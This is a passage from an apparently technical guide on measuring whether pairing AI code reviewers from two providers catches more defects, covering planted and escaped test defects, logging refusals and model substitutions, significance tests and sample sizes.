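An adjudicator from a third provider would have different gaps, but the decision would still rest on one model. A team can instead use two adjudicators and drop a finding only if both reject it. Suppose 75 of 100 findings are correct, and each adjudicator wrongly rejects 20% of the correct ones and wrongly upholds 30% of the false ones. One adjudicator passes on 60 correct findings and 7 or 8 false ones. Two adjudicators whose errors are independent pass on 72 correct findings and about 13 false ones. For a payment system, finding 12 more real defects easily justifies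 about five more false alarms.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the adjudicator's opinion is better still. If a reviewer claims that the program loses data and can supply a test to demonstrate it, running the test settles whether the loss happens. But a reviewer may write a test for a requirement that nobody asked for, so a test can't settle how the program should behave. The person responsible for the requirement should decide that.

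The team also has to keep the rejected findings, or nobody will know what the adjudicator removed. Reading a random sample of them can catch correct findings that the adjudicator rejected. If 10 of 200 rejected findings were correct, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one of them.

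## How to test a particular pair of platforms

A team can test whether its own two platforms are worth combining by giving a reviewer from each the same known defects. It can't determine this from published results, because a reviewer's miss rate varies with the author and the kind of work. Below, Claude writes the team's code, reviewer A is Claude in a fresh session, and reviewer B is a GPT model in Codex.

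### Choosing the defects

The best test material is defects that escaped earlier checks and were found later, through an outage, a complaint or a reverted change. The team restores each change as it was when merged and has the reviewers read that version. These defects are real mistakes by the team's authors, but the collection can be biased. If A already reviews every change, the collection will contain only defects that A missed, and none that A caught but B would have missed. B will then look better than A even if the two are equally good. Adding the defects that A caught before the merge corrects for this, but defects that nobody has noticed yet will still be absent.

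Escaped defects are scarce, so most teams will also need to plant some, but planted defects tend to be easier to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on code in Verilog, a language for describing chip circuits. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs that a language model had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Each planted bug changed a single operator, such as a comparison sign.

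The gap was far larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), where the best model's F1 score was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real pull requests. Some of that gap comes from the size of the changes, since the typical planted change had 5 lines and the typical real one had 117. The real bugs also had rougher labels, which a program took from the lines each fix changed.

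A team can grade its planted defects for realism and drop the crude ones. *BuggyMLE* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for open sabotage covered by a made-up comment, to 5, for a subtle defect that looks like an honest mistake. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that planted code may stand out by its style, and that a reviewer who reports a genuine older bug in the same file is marked down for a false alarm. A person or a third model should plant the defects, so that neither reviewer checks defects it planted itself.

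Each defect also needs a test that fails with it and passes without it. Even then, a module can be mislabeled as buggy. Mahmud found six such modules that failed only because of quirks in the simulator, and they accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

The repaired versions serve as correct changes for counting false alarms. Without them, the test would miss the kind of error that was more common in Mahmud's test, where the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Someone also has to read the findings, because a reviewer can flag a faulty change for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

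### What to record

For every review, the team records the model it requested, the model that answered, the harness version, the full instructions, the time and the price. Xiang and colleagues also kept the raw outputs and a checksum of each prompt, so that others can confirm that the reviewers received the same instructions.

Security defects are probably the most likely to trigger a provider's safety filters, so failed calls need particular care when testing them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models decline a request with a normal response marked as a refusal, rather than an error. A program that only counts findings would record this as a clean review. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a blocked request returns an error, but for some customers the error can arrive partway through an answer and leave an incomplete review.

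A provider may also answer with a weaker model than the one requested. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how Codex rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and says that the request logs show which model responded. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that a conversation in Claude's apps stays on the less capable model after such a switch. Each review should therefore start in a new conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing tool, records which model produced each answer.

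These records don't help if a gateway misreports which model it used. For open-weight models, a team can run the audit in *API-TAIL*, which takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings.

The team should retry failed calls by the same rule on both platforms, then report the results twice, once without the failures and once counting them as misses. Eight of Song's 14 failed calls came from one kind of review. Xiang and colleagues analysed only tasks on which every set-up produced a valid program. That compares models fairly, but a buyer also needs to know how often a platform delivers nothing.

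### Three arrangements at one price

The test compares two reviews by A, two by B, and one by each, all in separate sessions and with the same budget for each option. The budget matters because some models' reviews cost more than others'. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-5.5 review of GPT-5.5's programs added about $0.12 per task and a Claude review about $0.25, so the price of one Claude review would have bought two from GPT-5.5.

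Every arrangement gets two attempts because, if the team compared A alone with A and B together, any gain could come from the second attempt. The mixed pair must also beat both same-model pairs. Beating only the worse one is no evidence of useful diversity, because the mixed pair does no worse than that one on average, as with separately written programs. If A is at least as likely as B to find each defect, a second run of A is at least as likely as a run of B to catch whatever the first run of A missed, so running A twice is at least as good as mixing. The mixed pair can therefore beat both only if A is better on some defects and B on others, which is what people mean by different blind spots. Song's mixed pair clearly beat only one of the two same-model pairs.

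The result of a single run can depend on luck. Three fresh-session Claude reviews of Song's 150 errors found 56, 37 and 29 of them. If a team runs each reviewer three times, it can average over three pairs of A runs, three pairs of B runs and nine mixed pairs.

### An invented example

Suppose a team collects 100 defects that its human reviewers and tests missed before it started using AI review. It plants 200 more defects and adds 200 correct changes. Each review costs $1.50, so a pair of reviews costs $3 per change. Before starting, the team decides to adopt the mixed pair if it catches more defects than both same-model pairs, by more than chance would explain, and if the team spends less than two hours on false alarms for each extra defect caught.

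To keep the example short, it uses one pair of each kind. The first run of each reviewer gives this table.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| A missed it | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 186 | 114 | 300 |

The two reviewers missed the same 60 defects, whereas about 46 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent. Together they found 240 of the 300 defects, a union recall of 80%. The next table breaks the results down by type and counts severe defects again in the last row.

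| Defects | Number | Missed by A twice | Missed by B twice | Missed by A with B | Union recall, A with B | False alarms, A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 120 | 30 | 32 | 20 | 83% | 14 |
| Security | 80 | 10 | 26 | 11 | 86% | 16 |
| Missing cases | 60 | 32 | 10 | 12 | 80% | 7 |
| Performance | 40 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 58% | 3 |
| **All** | **300** | **90** | **84** | **60** | **80%** | **40** |
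| Severe only | 40 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 85% | 15 |

A is better at finding security problems, and B is better at finding missing cases. Nobody knows in advance which type of problem a new change contains, so the team can't send each change to the better reviewer. Mixing the two doesn't help with performance problems.

The exact McNemar test, which Xiang and colleagues also used, counts only the defects on which two arrangements differ. Suppose the mixed pair found 42 defects that running B twice missed, and missed 18 that running B twice found. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 1,000. Against running A twice, the split is 48 to 18, which is even less likely, so the mixed pair passes the first condition.

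Running A twice raised 24 false alarms on the 200 sound changes, running B twice raised 50, and the mixed pair raised 40, with no more than one per change. If the team merges 1,000 changes a month and 100 of them have one defect each, the mixed pair catches 10 more defects than running A twice but raises 72 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the extra 72 take 12 hours, or 1.2 hours per extra defect caught. The mixed pair catches 8 more defects than running B twice and raises 45 fewer false alarms.

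The team adopts the mixed pair but keeps collecting escaped defects for a second test, because most of the evidence comes from planted ones. On the 100 escaped defects alone, the split between the mixed pair and B twice is 13 to 7, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

A single agreement percentage would have been much less informative. A and B agree on 62% of the defects (126 that both found and 60 that both missed). If they had both found 180 and both missed 6, they would still agree on 62%, but they would both miss only 2% of the defects instead of 20%. Including sound changes usually raises the agreement percentage further, because both reviewers pass most of them.

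### How many defects are enough

The exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count. For a one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence, the team looks for the rate p at which k or fewer joint misses among n defects would occur only 5% of the time. In a spreadsheet this is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). When k is 0 the equation is short:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

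If a test of 300 defects produces no joint miss, the upper limit p on the joint miss rate is 0.99%, so the pair could still miss about one defect in a hundred. One joint miss raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

| Joint miss rate to rule out | Defects needed, with no joint miss |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

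A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper limit than a one-sided interval because it leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. Chen's models never all failed together on the 130 science questions, so the upper limit on their rate of joint failure is 2.8% two-sided and 2.3% one-sided.

In the invented example, the two-sided interval for all defects runs from about 16% to 25%. For severe defects, 6 joint misses out of 40 give an interval from 6% to 30%, which is too wide to show whether the pair does better or worse on them. Even with no joint misses, a sample of 40 severe defects could only rule out a joint-miss rate above 7%. A team that sees ten severe defects a year would need about thirty years to collect 299. It therefore can't rely on this kind of test alone for rare, severe failures.

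Comparing arrangements also takes large samples. If two arrangements differ on a fifth of the defects, as the mixed pair and running B twice do here, the team needs over 600 defects for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points. The gain in GitHub's equal-budget test was about that size. The calculations also assume that the defects are drawn independently from the population the team cares about. Ten bugs from one badly planned change provide less information than ten from different changes. If planted bugs are too easy to catch, no interval corrects for that.

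### Trying a check of another kind

The second $1.50 might be better spent on something other than a model. The team can test any other check by putting it in B's place and filling in the same table. In the example, the cheapest trial is to run a static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, on the 60 defects that both models missed. If it finds 15 of them, including 12 performance defects, it has caught most of the defects in the category where mixing the models gained nothing.

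Kumar and colleagues' findings give some reason to expect such a result. Four of their five models caught no performance bugs and the fifth caught 4.5%, while all five caught about 70% of the security bugs. They recommend static analysis for performance bugs because the cause often lies in how much data the program handles, which a diff doesn't show. However, they didn't test a static analyser on the same bugs.

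Running tests shows what a program does on the inputs that someone thought to try. A proof checker can cover every input, but only for a property that someone has written down. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes using this approach on a trading platform, where AI agents searched for proofs and separate checking programs decided whether to accept them. The work exposed four bugs in production code, one of which overcharged customers by a factor of a trillion. Falda argues that checkers add more when their methods differ, such as a proof and a search through possible states, than when they are as closely related as the proof assistants Coq and Lean. Falda works for the company Bullish and did not compare the method with a second language model. A person still has to vouch that some of the proved statements match the original requirements.

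A human specialist may know about a policy that appears in none of the files, but at $90 an hour, $3 buys only two minutes of their time. The team can instead give specialists the riskiest changes, and include some with known defects to measure what the specialists catch.

### When to repeat the test

A result holds only for the versions tested. The team should rerun all three arrangements when either reviewer's model changes, since an update to B could make two reviews by B the best choice. If the author model changes, the team should also use new defects, because the new model will make different mistakes. Changes to the harness, the review instructions or the safety filters can also affect the results.

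Some of these changes are easy to miss. GitHub upgraded the model behind Copilot's critic about a month after launch, and OpenAI warns that the model behind an alias (a general name such as "the latest version") can change. Pinning an exact version helps where the provider allows it.

Between full tests, a small fixed set of defects can show whether performance has dropped. If the mixed pair normally catches 48 of 60 chosen defects, a score of 40 or lower would occur by chance only about once in a hundred runs, so it justifies a closer look. The set should stay private and out of the prompts, or the reviewers may improve on it without improving at anything else. A full rerun of the invented test takes 2,000 reviews and costs $3,000, probably less than the staff time needed to collect and label the defects.
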